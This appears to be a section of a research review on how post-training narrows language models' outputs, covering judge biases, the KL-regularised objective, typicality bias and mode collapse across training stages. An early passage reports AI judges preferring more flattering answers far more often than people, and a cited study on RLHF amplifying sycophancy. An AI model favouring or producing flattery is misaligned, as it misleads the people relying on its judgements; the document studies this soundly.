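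*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Reward models had not shown a stronger preference for flattery than people did. The judges' other large disagreements with people were over length and vagueness. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

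An AI judge's bias toward longer answers seems to depend on its instructions. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 gives a general verdict, winning answers were on average 36% longer than losing ones. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, winning answers were only 13% longer. The answers that Arena's voters preferred were 20% longer. The comparison is rough because the three datasets contain different answers, but it suggests that developers can reduce a judge's bias toward length by asking more specific questions.

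### A taste for machine-like stories

AI judges could also narrow a policy's range by preferring the kind of text that models already write. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people and an AI judge to rate 100 stories by human writers and 100 by five language models. The raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written it.

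People rated the human and AI stories about equally, with the AI stories slightly ahead in authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on every quality. For novelty, its average rating was 4.20 for the human stories and 4.90 for the AI stories, while people's averages were 3.03 and 3.18.

For creativity itself, the difference was much smaller. The judge gave every AI story the maximum score of 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90. That 0.10 gap is about the same as the 0.11 gap in people's scores, and it is statistically significant only because the judge's scores barely varied. With so many scores at the maximum, we can't tell how strongly the judge would have preferred one story to another.

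Tutone and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. The judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 qualities, including originality and surprise. People showed the same tendency on most qualities, but only weakly. Human stories may be less predictable than AI ones, which would make it hard to tell a preference for AI stories from a preference for predictable ones.

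Reward models show a related tendency to give some language models' styles a small bonus and others a small penalty. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical an answer was of one language model than of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative.

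### Whether post-training changes a judge's taste

These studies tested only finished models, so they can't show whether post-training caused the judges' preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. It tested each version both as a writer of very short stories and as a judge of the other family's stories. If post-training narrows both what a model writes and what it prefers, a judge should increasingly favor the kind of predictable stories it was trained to write.

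The writing did become more predictable. The researchers measured a story's surprise as the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability that a separate model gave each token. With the other family's base model as the scoring model, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than those from the base version, and stories from the trained Zephyr versions were 24% to 25% less surprising. Nearly all of the drop came with SFT.

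To measure taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge 200 pairs of stories in both orders, asked which was better, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then estimated how this probability changed with the difference in surprise between the stories, holding length fixed. A negative slope means the judge favours predictable stories.

| Judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
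| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final version | −0.069 | same as DPO |

A slope of −0.057 is small. The two stories in a pair differed by 0.40 units of surprise on average, so the OLMo-2 base model was only about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable one. Training barely changed this for OLMo-2, and the Zephyr estimates moved in the opposite direction.

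The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out a modest effect. The upper limit on the shift towards predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's original preference could therefore have doubled without the study detecting it.

Post-training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, both base models chose a story over a scrambled copy of its own words about nine times in ten. Every trained judge failed this test. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". All the judges passed when asked which story was better. Trained judges also became more sensitive to length. When asked which story was better, Zephyr increasingly favoured longer stories and OLMo-2 shorter ones.

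These results do not necessarily contradict those of Tutone and colleagues. Their judge compared human stories with AI stories, while Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges saw only AI stories, which probably differ less from one another. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how preferences change during training, not how strong they are at the end. A judge could acquire a preference for predictable text in pretraining and keep it through post-training. OLMo-2's base model already tended to prefer such text. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges also had only 7 billion parameters, so larger judges might behave differently.

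Each pair in the main experiment compared stories from different training stages, so a judge that favoured later-stage stories for some other reason would appear to be responding to predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to avoid this by producing predictable and unpredictable stories with a single model, but the unpredictable ones were often incoherent. In one, a river was missing from a map that showed it. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable story in six. Until someone can produce unpredictable stories that are reliably coherent, it will be hard to tell whether a judge prefers predictable writing or coherent writing.

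## Why does the tuned model settle on one kind of answer?

If raters choose the structured answer in 60% of comparisons, the optimal model under the usual training objective writes structured answers much more than 60% of the time. The formula for this solution shows how a slight preference can have such a large effect. It also suggests ways a model's output can narrow without any preference about style.

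### The solution of the objective

For a single prompt, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof of the solution, which the inventors of DPO had already published. Dividing the objective by β does not change which policy is best, so the policy has to maximise the average, over its own answers, of:

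r(x, y)/β + ln π_ref(y | x) − ln π(y | x)

The first two terms are the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Let Z(x) be the sum of that product over all possible answers. Dividing the product by Z(x) turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The objective is then ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. DPO has the same optimal policy.

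In other words, each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, and training multiplies that probability by exp(r/β). Z(x) only makes the results add up to 1, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Suppose the reference model is a base model that uses the assistant register in 40% of its answers, and raters prefer this register to the alternatives in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the register's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the register by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The odds rise from 0.67 to about 38, so the tuned model uses the register about 97% of the time. That share would be 50% at β = 1 and 99.95% at β = 0.05.

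### From a mild majority to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the same result in terms of the raters. If a share p of them prefers one answer to another, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to:

π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and the reference model gives both equally often, the policy gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. With the same β and a reference model that uses both equally often, the policy would write paragraphs about once in four million answers.

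Very weak preferences can matter too. Juzek and Ward's participants chose the text with more overused words 52.4% of the time, which may be due to chance. If the preference is real, tuning on it would multiply the odds of such a text by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01.

Slocum and colleagues apply the argument to synonyms. They expect the optimal policy to settle on one of two words even when a person with no strong preference would pick each about half the time. This requires at least a slight preference, because at exactly 50–50 the optimal policy keeps the reference model's mixture. If people prefer one word 51% of the time and the reference model uses both equally, the optimal policy uses the favoured word 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

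Near-unanimity can be appropriate. If the 40% of choices that went against the assistant register were mistakes, a policy that ignores them filters out noise, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority can help for this reason. But if those choices came from people who like plain prose, the policy has lost a real preference. The preference data look the same in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' choices are unstable, which suggests that the choices include both mistakes and real preferences.

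These percentages describe the optimum, which training may not reach. Developers often stop training early, and Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the imbalance without removing it, because the optimum itself is lopsided. The scale of the reward is also uncertain. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a reward model that has overfitted its data may exaggerate the gaps between answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may then partly correct the scores, in which case its distorting effect would be fairly small. According to the formula, a larger β should also preserve more variety, but in at least one experiment a larger KL penalty did not restore diversity.

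### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Both papers attribute the imbalance to the KL penalty, which reverses an earlier view. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution and that the penalty prevents this. Xiao and colleagues agree that the distribution collapses without the penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, a policy that only maximises reward gives that answer every time.

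The penalty does help, then, but at the usual settings it helps very little. In the register example it leaves the other registers with about 3% instead of nothing. Slocum and colleagues explain why developers can't easily fix this by adjusting β. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when its answers are more spread out. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. The penalty therefore encourages variety and discourages unlikely text, and β sets the strength of both effects. A developer who lowers β so that the policy can learn from the reward also weakens the incentive for variety.

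Xiao and colleagues focus more on the reference model. They use the term "preference collapse" for when a policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences, and show that this can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, but the reference model gives one of them 99% of the time. The two answers have equal rewards, so the tuned policy also gives that answer 99% of the time, whatever the value of β.

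Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models and compared the probabilities to see how common such imbalances are. The reference model usually assigned one answer an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1.

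This is weaker evidence about register than it may seem. A model can assign one 200-word text a million times the probability of another and still write in many styles, because each style includes an enormous number of texts. Preference collapse between two strings matters more directly when they are the only options, as in a survey question.

### Typicality bias

The register example gives every answer in a register the same reward, so the formula keeps those answers in their original proportions. The example therefore does not explain why the tuned model repeats itself within a register.

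Zhang and colleagues propose that raters have a further preference, for familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to an answer, and they split the reward into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

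Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Substituting this reward into the solution gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The noise cancels, and the typicality term becomes an extra power of the reference probability, because exp(α · ln π_ref / β) equals π_ref^(α/β). When several answers are equally useful, their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. This would matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

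To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

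The table applies α = 0.57 to four equally useful answers. γ is 1.57 when β is 1, and 6.7 when β is 0.1.

| Share in the base model | Tuned share at β = 1 | Tuned share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47.9% | 86.6% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 0.01% |

These figures, including the 86.6%, illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of its effect in real prose, because the fitted α and a laboratory's β may be on different scales. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token answer the fitted value corresponds to a γ of only about 1.03 at β = 0.1. An exponent this close to 1 can still have an effect, because the log-probabilities of long answers may differ by tens of units.

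The test also can't show that raters like familiar wording for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, relevance or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one, in which case α would partly measure usefulness. Length could also contribute to α, because raters often favour longer answers and each new token tends to be easier to predict when more text precedes it.

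Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. The researchers could not match these pairs for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one dataset, and another mixes several kinds of label. The rates were lowest, at about 52% to 56%, for a dataset in which people compared summaries.

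If the bias is real, collecting more preferences of the same kind won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias, because it would accurately reflect the raters' preferences.

Typicality bias would also help explain why raising the temperature did not restore variety in Janus's tests. Raising π_ref to the power γ resembles lowering the temperature, but it acts on whole answers. A user's temperature setting acts on one token at a time, so raising it does not undo the change. Slocum and colleagues show two short stories by a DPO-trained model, both with a doctor called Amelia who has an ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, the characters vary more, but one story breaks down into fragments of code.

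### Sharpening and shift

The formula with γ includes two kinds of narrowing, sharpening and shift. Sharpening makes the reference model's common answers more common. A shift moves probability towards answers with features that raters like, even if the reference model seldom produced them. Typicality bias causes sharpening, while a preference for headings causes a shift unless headings were already the usual choice.

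Suppose a layout appears in only 1% of the reference model's answers. Sharpening alone would make it rarer. But at β = 0.1, its share rises to 37% if raters prefer it in 60% of comparisons, and to 98% if they prefer it in 70%.

β determines whether a rare favourite overtakes a common rival. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that two answers end up equally likely when

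β = [ r(B) − r(A) ] / [ ln π_ref(A) − ln π_ref(B) ]

where A is the more common answer and B has the higher reward. For the layout that starts at 1% and wins 60% of comparisons, this value is about 0.088. Below it the layout becomes the majority choice, and above it the old habits stay ahead. The usual range of β, from 0.01 to 0.1, lies mostly below that value, so even a mild preference could be enough to establish a rare layout.

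A register can also spread when its average reward is lower, provided raters like its best answers enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general condition for training to amplify a behaviour. The condition depends on the average of exp(r/β), which gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose half of all formatted answers score 0.5 and half score 1.5, while every plain answer scores 1.1. Plain answers score higher on average, but at β = 0.1 the average of exp(r/β) is about 27 times as high for formatted answers. If the two kinds were equally common before tuning, about 96% of the tuned model's answers would be formatted.

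Preference tuning can't amplify a style the reference model never produces, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever the reward. The demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore matter even if raters cause most of the later change. SFT can make headings and lists reasonably common, and preference tuning can then make them nearly universal.

### Which one explains headings and bullet points?

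If tuning shifts a model's style, formatting should increase when the reward favours it, even from a low starting point. *BLEUBERI* (2025) compares models trained in different ways from the same base model. Models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model used the most markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Models that had only imitated example answers used less, which fits a shift driven by learned preferences.

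But *BLEUBERI* also trained models using BLEU as the reward. BLEU measures how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, so it involves no learned preferences. The BLEU-trained models also used more markdown than the SFT models, though less than those trained on the reward model. This may be because the reference answers were heavily formatted, or because reinforcement learning strengthened a habit from pretraining. *BLEUBERI* favours the second explanation for some stock phrases that were rare in the base models' output but appeared in its trained Qwen models' answers.

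*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify which model wrote an answer using only counts of markdown elements, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. The classifier was accurate for chat assistants and instruction-tuned models, but only marginally so for base models. ChatGPT tended to add headings and put key points in bold, while many of Claude's answers had neither.

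Formatting therefore seems to become distinctive during post-training. If tuning only strengthened a habit that all base models shared, the assistants should have become more alike. Different raters, instructions and demonstrations explain the differences more naturally. Sharpening could still contribute, because tuning may enlarge small differences between base models. Ansari's models, for example, settled on different numbers.

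In one small experiment, however, the tuned model used less formatting than the base model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared text on the same topics from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, about ten essays' worth from each. The base version produced 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced 5 in 9,241. Ten essays are too few to establish a rate, and headings and bullets suit essays less than they suit practical advice. Still, the result shows that a base model can use formatting readily and that post-training can suppress it.

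On balance, a shift better explains the headings and bullet points. People and reward models both like structure, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues got policies to use more lists and bold text by changing a small part of the preference data. Sharpening better explains the repeated coffee pun, since no rater is likely to have wanted that joke every time. Nobody appears to have run the decisive test for formatting, which would measure how often the reference model uses each layout, use the formula to combine those frequencies with the reward model's scores, and compare the resulting prediction with the tuned model's behaviour.

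### Collapse from the objective alone

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective can specify a narrow target even without any bias towards typical text or a particular style, because small differences in score can produce very large differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, that answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other when β is 0.001.

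A reward model's scores are decimal numbers, so two jokes will almost never tie. If one joke scores 0.3 higher than another for no good reason, tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the other by 20. Arbitrary errors in the reward model could reduce thousands of acceptable jokes to a few, even if the raters had no view about which was best. Typicality bias or overlapping pretraining text better explains why models from different companies compare time to a river, since independent errors should lead to different metaphors.

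When the rewards are exactly equal, the optimal policy keeps the answers in the reference model's proportions, whatever the value of β. Four equally rewarded answers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would keep those shares, so equal rewards add no imbalance at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a cause of collapse, because a rare correct answer never becomes as likely as a common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), their plain-language summary, describes the problem as a bias in the reference policy that persists.

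The answers narrowed more than this in their experiment. They trained a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally when the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model gave more often, but some settled on 2.

The objective's solution can't explain why some runs settled on 2, because equal rewards should have left 1 ahead. Something in the training process must have pushed those models away from their starting proportions.

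### A feedback loop during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation of that kind. Expected return is the average reward, calculated with the policy's own probabilities, so an outcome that the policy produces often has more influence on the next update. They study a simplified learner with one adjustable number per outcome and no KL penalty. As it follows the gradient of the average reward, the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes at this rate:

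d/dt ln( p_A / p_B ) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Here, a is the advantage, which is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. If A and B have the same positive advantage but A is more common, the right-hand side is positive and A's lead over B grows, which gives A even more influence on the next update.

Suppose answers A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The policy starts with 50% on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. Its average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The update signal is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B, so A's lead over B grows even though the two are equally good. If these updates continue until C has fallen to 1%, A has about 78% and B about 21%. When C reaches 0.1%, A has about 90%.

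The loop continues only while some outcomes earn less reward than others. Sinha and colleagues write that equal rewards do not prevent collapse, but if every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. In the example, the advantages of A and B shrink as C disappears, so the drift keeps slowing. Full collapse is the limit, and a real training run might stop well before it.

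They also describe collapse as inevitable and say that a KL penalty merely opposes it. But with a penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions at the optimum derived above. The feedback loop should therefore matter most when the penalty is weak or absent, as it is in much of RLVR. According to *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from Lambert's RLHF Book course, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn. As tool-using models spread, developers are restoring some regularisation, but it limits drift from the version of the policy that generated the training answers, not from a fixed reference model.

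Without the penalty, the objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety among correct answers. A policy that always gives the same correct proof gets the same reward as one that alternates among ten. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies collapse in this setting and reviews several other explanations for it. In one, training amplifies the base model's imbalance among correct answers. In another, easy prompts that the model nearly always gets right cause much of the narrowing.

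Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. A policy trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of its probability on one region, despite an added incentive for variety. But a grid world differs greatly from prose. A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each possible answer, so training it on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. This could spread the gains in probability or concentrate them further.

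In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained language models for mathematics from scratch on known mixtures of data, then applied three reinforcement learning methods. With each method, the models converged on one dominant way of writing their answers, already present in the pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different ways, even when trained on the same mixture. The reward did not depend on human preferences, so at least this kind of sharpening does not need raters.

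### What is left for raters to explain

If GX-Chen, Sinha and their colleagues are right, raters are not needed to explain why a policy repeats itself. Small errors in a reward model or an automatic check for correct answers could also cause repetition. Typicality bias would then be one of several sources of sharpening, and removing it from the preference data would not be enough to restore variety.

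Raters are still the better explanation for which style the model settles on. The objective contains nothing about headings, hedges or politeness, and a check on a mathematical answer usually doesn't either. Raters or AI judges can favor one style, and training on the objective then turns that preference into a habit. If the raters disliked lists, the same training should produce a model that almost never writes one, and it might be just as repetitive.

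None of these arguments covers SFT, yet OLMo-2 had already moved away from the requested distributions after that stage.

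## Do the raters cause the narrowing, or does it begin earlier?

A model normally learns from demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) before it is trained on raters' choices. If most of the variety disappears during SFT, those later choices can't be the main cause. Several groups have compared models saved at the end of each stage, and they disagree about where the loss occurs, partly because they used different data and measures. Raters may also contribute indirectly to a loss during SFT, because developers often take demonstrations from models trained on earlier raters' choices.

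### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 posts with summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 comparisons by human annotators, and applied RLHF with β set to 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they then sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model.

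Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF in wording and embedding distance, though not in how often they contradicted each other. RLHF reduced variety across different posts only slightly. The study doesn't include the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. But its annotators were people, whereas most later comparisons of training stages rely on preferences from AI judges.

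Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model as a filter, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 summaries by the SFT model. Across different posts, the filtered summaries were about as varied in wording and embedding distance as the unfiltered ones, or more so. The annotators' preferences therefore did not by themselves make summaries of different posts more alike. But a filter can only choose among summaries the SFT model already writes, while reinforcement learning can take the model beyond them.

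When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the weight on the KL penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, but the variety among summaries of one post also fell. In theory, a larger penalty should preserve more variety, and they don't explain why it didn't. Something in the training process, and not only the objective, probably contributed to the loss.

For general instructions, the researchers tested models from an earlier project and saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts and the RLHF model's answers were longer. Another possible explanation is that the SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. If those answers were narrow, the SFT model would have been narrow too, leaving less variety for a second round of RLHF to remove.

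*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguished variety in the next token from variety in whole answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as finding that the collapse occurs in the reward step for creative tasks.

That distinction weakens the early reply to Janus's post, which found no special effect of RLHF. The reply measured the spread of next-token probabilities on a handful of prompts, most of them requests for a random number. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not strongly favor 97 as its predecessor had. The reply suggested that this was because of the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. But a commenter pointed out that every story could end at a wedding party even if each next word remained hard to predict.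 The same commenter had found it much harder to get text-davinci-003 than text-davinci-002 to change the kind of poem it wrote.

### Three lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of Olmo 3 models, all trained from one base model with 7 billion parameters. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. For 15 tasks, from school mathematics to stories, they took 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written-out reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

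| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines used the same three methods, so the methods alone can't explain why they lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data. The demonstrations for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

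The figures for Instruct are easy to misread because its developers started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That first round of SFT had already reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level. A second round, on the Instruct demonstrations, raised it to 62%. DPO then lowered it to 39%, and it finished at 34%.

So nobody knows how much diversity the Instruct demonstrations would have removed from the base model. The 23-point loss in DPO is also hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO had more to remove in Instruct because Think had already collapsed. That is probably part of the answer, but DPO also removed a larger share of the diversity that remained, 37% in Instruct compared with about 11% in Think. The two lines also used different preference pairs, and DPO may have pushed the Instruct model back towards habits from its first round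 of SFT.

The averages also don't show how widely the results differed between tasks. The next table, calculated from the study's results, shows how much of the base model's diversity remained in each task.

| Task | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Think after SFT | Think after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 53% | 38% | 44% | 37% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 51% | 42% | 44% | 38% |
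| Contested subjects (PRISM) | 35% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | 39% | 36% | 48% | 46% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 93% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 80% | 27% | 30% | 21% |

On the first four tasks, which are the most open-ended, most of the loss was already present after SFT in both lines. DPO's large average effect in Instruct comes mainly from summaries, factual questions, and some mathematics and code tasks. The 23-point average therefore probably overstates DPO's effect on open-ended answers, which are where people usually complain about chatbots' sameness.

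Some of the lost variety was unwanted, because it consisted of different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another.

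On most tasks, making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning did not make the answers more varied. Summaries became much more varied, but also much worse. The reasoning format is therefore not the main cause of the sameness.

### What reinforcement learning leaves alone

The 93% for RL-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning reduces variety only slightly without SFT and DPO. But these models had also changed less, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety whatever the training method. The base model solved 56% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and the finished Think model solved 93%.

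The average also hides large losses on general instructions, where three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity. One was rewarded for writing code, one for following instructions and one for a general mixture of tasks. The two models rewarded for mathematics lost almost no diversity, and neither did a second code model, which had trained for more steps than the first. So reinforcement learning can narrow everyday answers without demonstrations, but the kind of reward doesn't fully explain when it does.

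None of the Olmo 3 results measure what human raters do. Most of the preference pairs came from a method called Delta Learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody has to judge them. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model. The 4% and 23% losses show the effect of training with DPO on preferences supplied by models. Pairs judged by people, whether hurried or careful, might have produced a larger or smaller loss.

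The study is also mainly about content. Embedding distance is barely sensitive to register, and Karouzos and colleagues found that wording often became more varied as meaning converged. For stories, their measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling similar stories in different words. Neither number shows whether it had settled on one tone or layout.

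### The case against DPO

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that SFT largely preserves variety and DPO destroys it. Liu took ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. If all ten fell into one group, the model effectively had only one answer to that question.

In the Zephyr family, this happened on none of the 200 questions for the base model, 1.5% (three questions) after SFT and 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO, so the evidence against DPO is only five additional questions. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 in SFT and to 8.01 in DPO, about the same loss at each stage. The next-token probabilities are better evidence for Liu's view, since their entropy fell by 0.12 in SFT and by 0.28 in DPO.

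The collapse hardly appeared in a second family, Tülu 3. The model gave a single answer to none of the 200 questions after SFT, and to one of them after DPO and reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-14B, the share of such questions rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished assistant, but that comparison doesn't separate the training stages. Liu concludes that the severity depends on the training recipe, which fits the Olmo 3 results better than a general rule that DPO causes the collapse.

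The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. TruthfulQA is one of the tasks on which DPO caused most of the loss of diversity in the Instruct line, reducing it from 93% of the base model's level to 45%. If Liu had asked for stories, SFT might have shown a larger loss. Liu's results also provide little evidence about human raters, because Zephyr's developers used preference pairs judged by GPT-4.

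The view that preference tuning causes most of the narrowing is still common. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) write that SFT reduces variety at the token level, while DPO and RLHF cause the large drop in variety across whole answers. They cite Kirk and Liu, among others, and name raters' typicality bias as a root cause. The Olmo 3 results contradict this account, since SFT caused a large drop in variety across whole answers there. The OLMo-2 results fall in between, with SFT and DPO doing about equal damage to the model's ability to reproduce a given distribution.

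### Does RLHF make the style worse?

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured style more directly and concluded that RLHF does not make the narrowing worse. The study covers 17 models and 24 features, including headings, lists, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion". Mahapatra divided each feature's frequency in a model's answers by its frequency in a large sample of human text, then averaged the 24 ratios. An average of 1 means the model uses these features about as often as people do.

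| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% |

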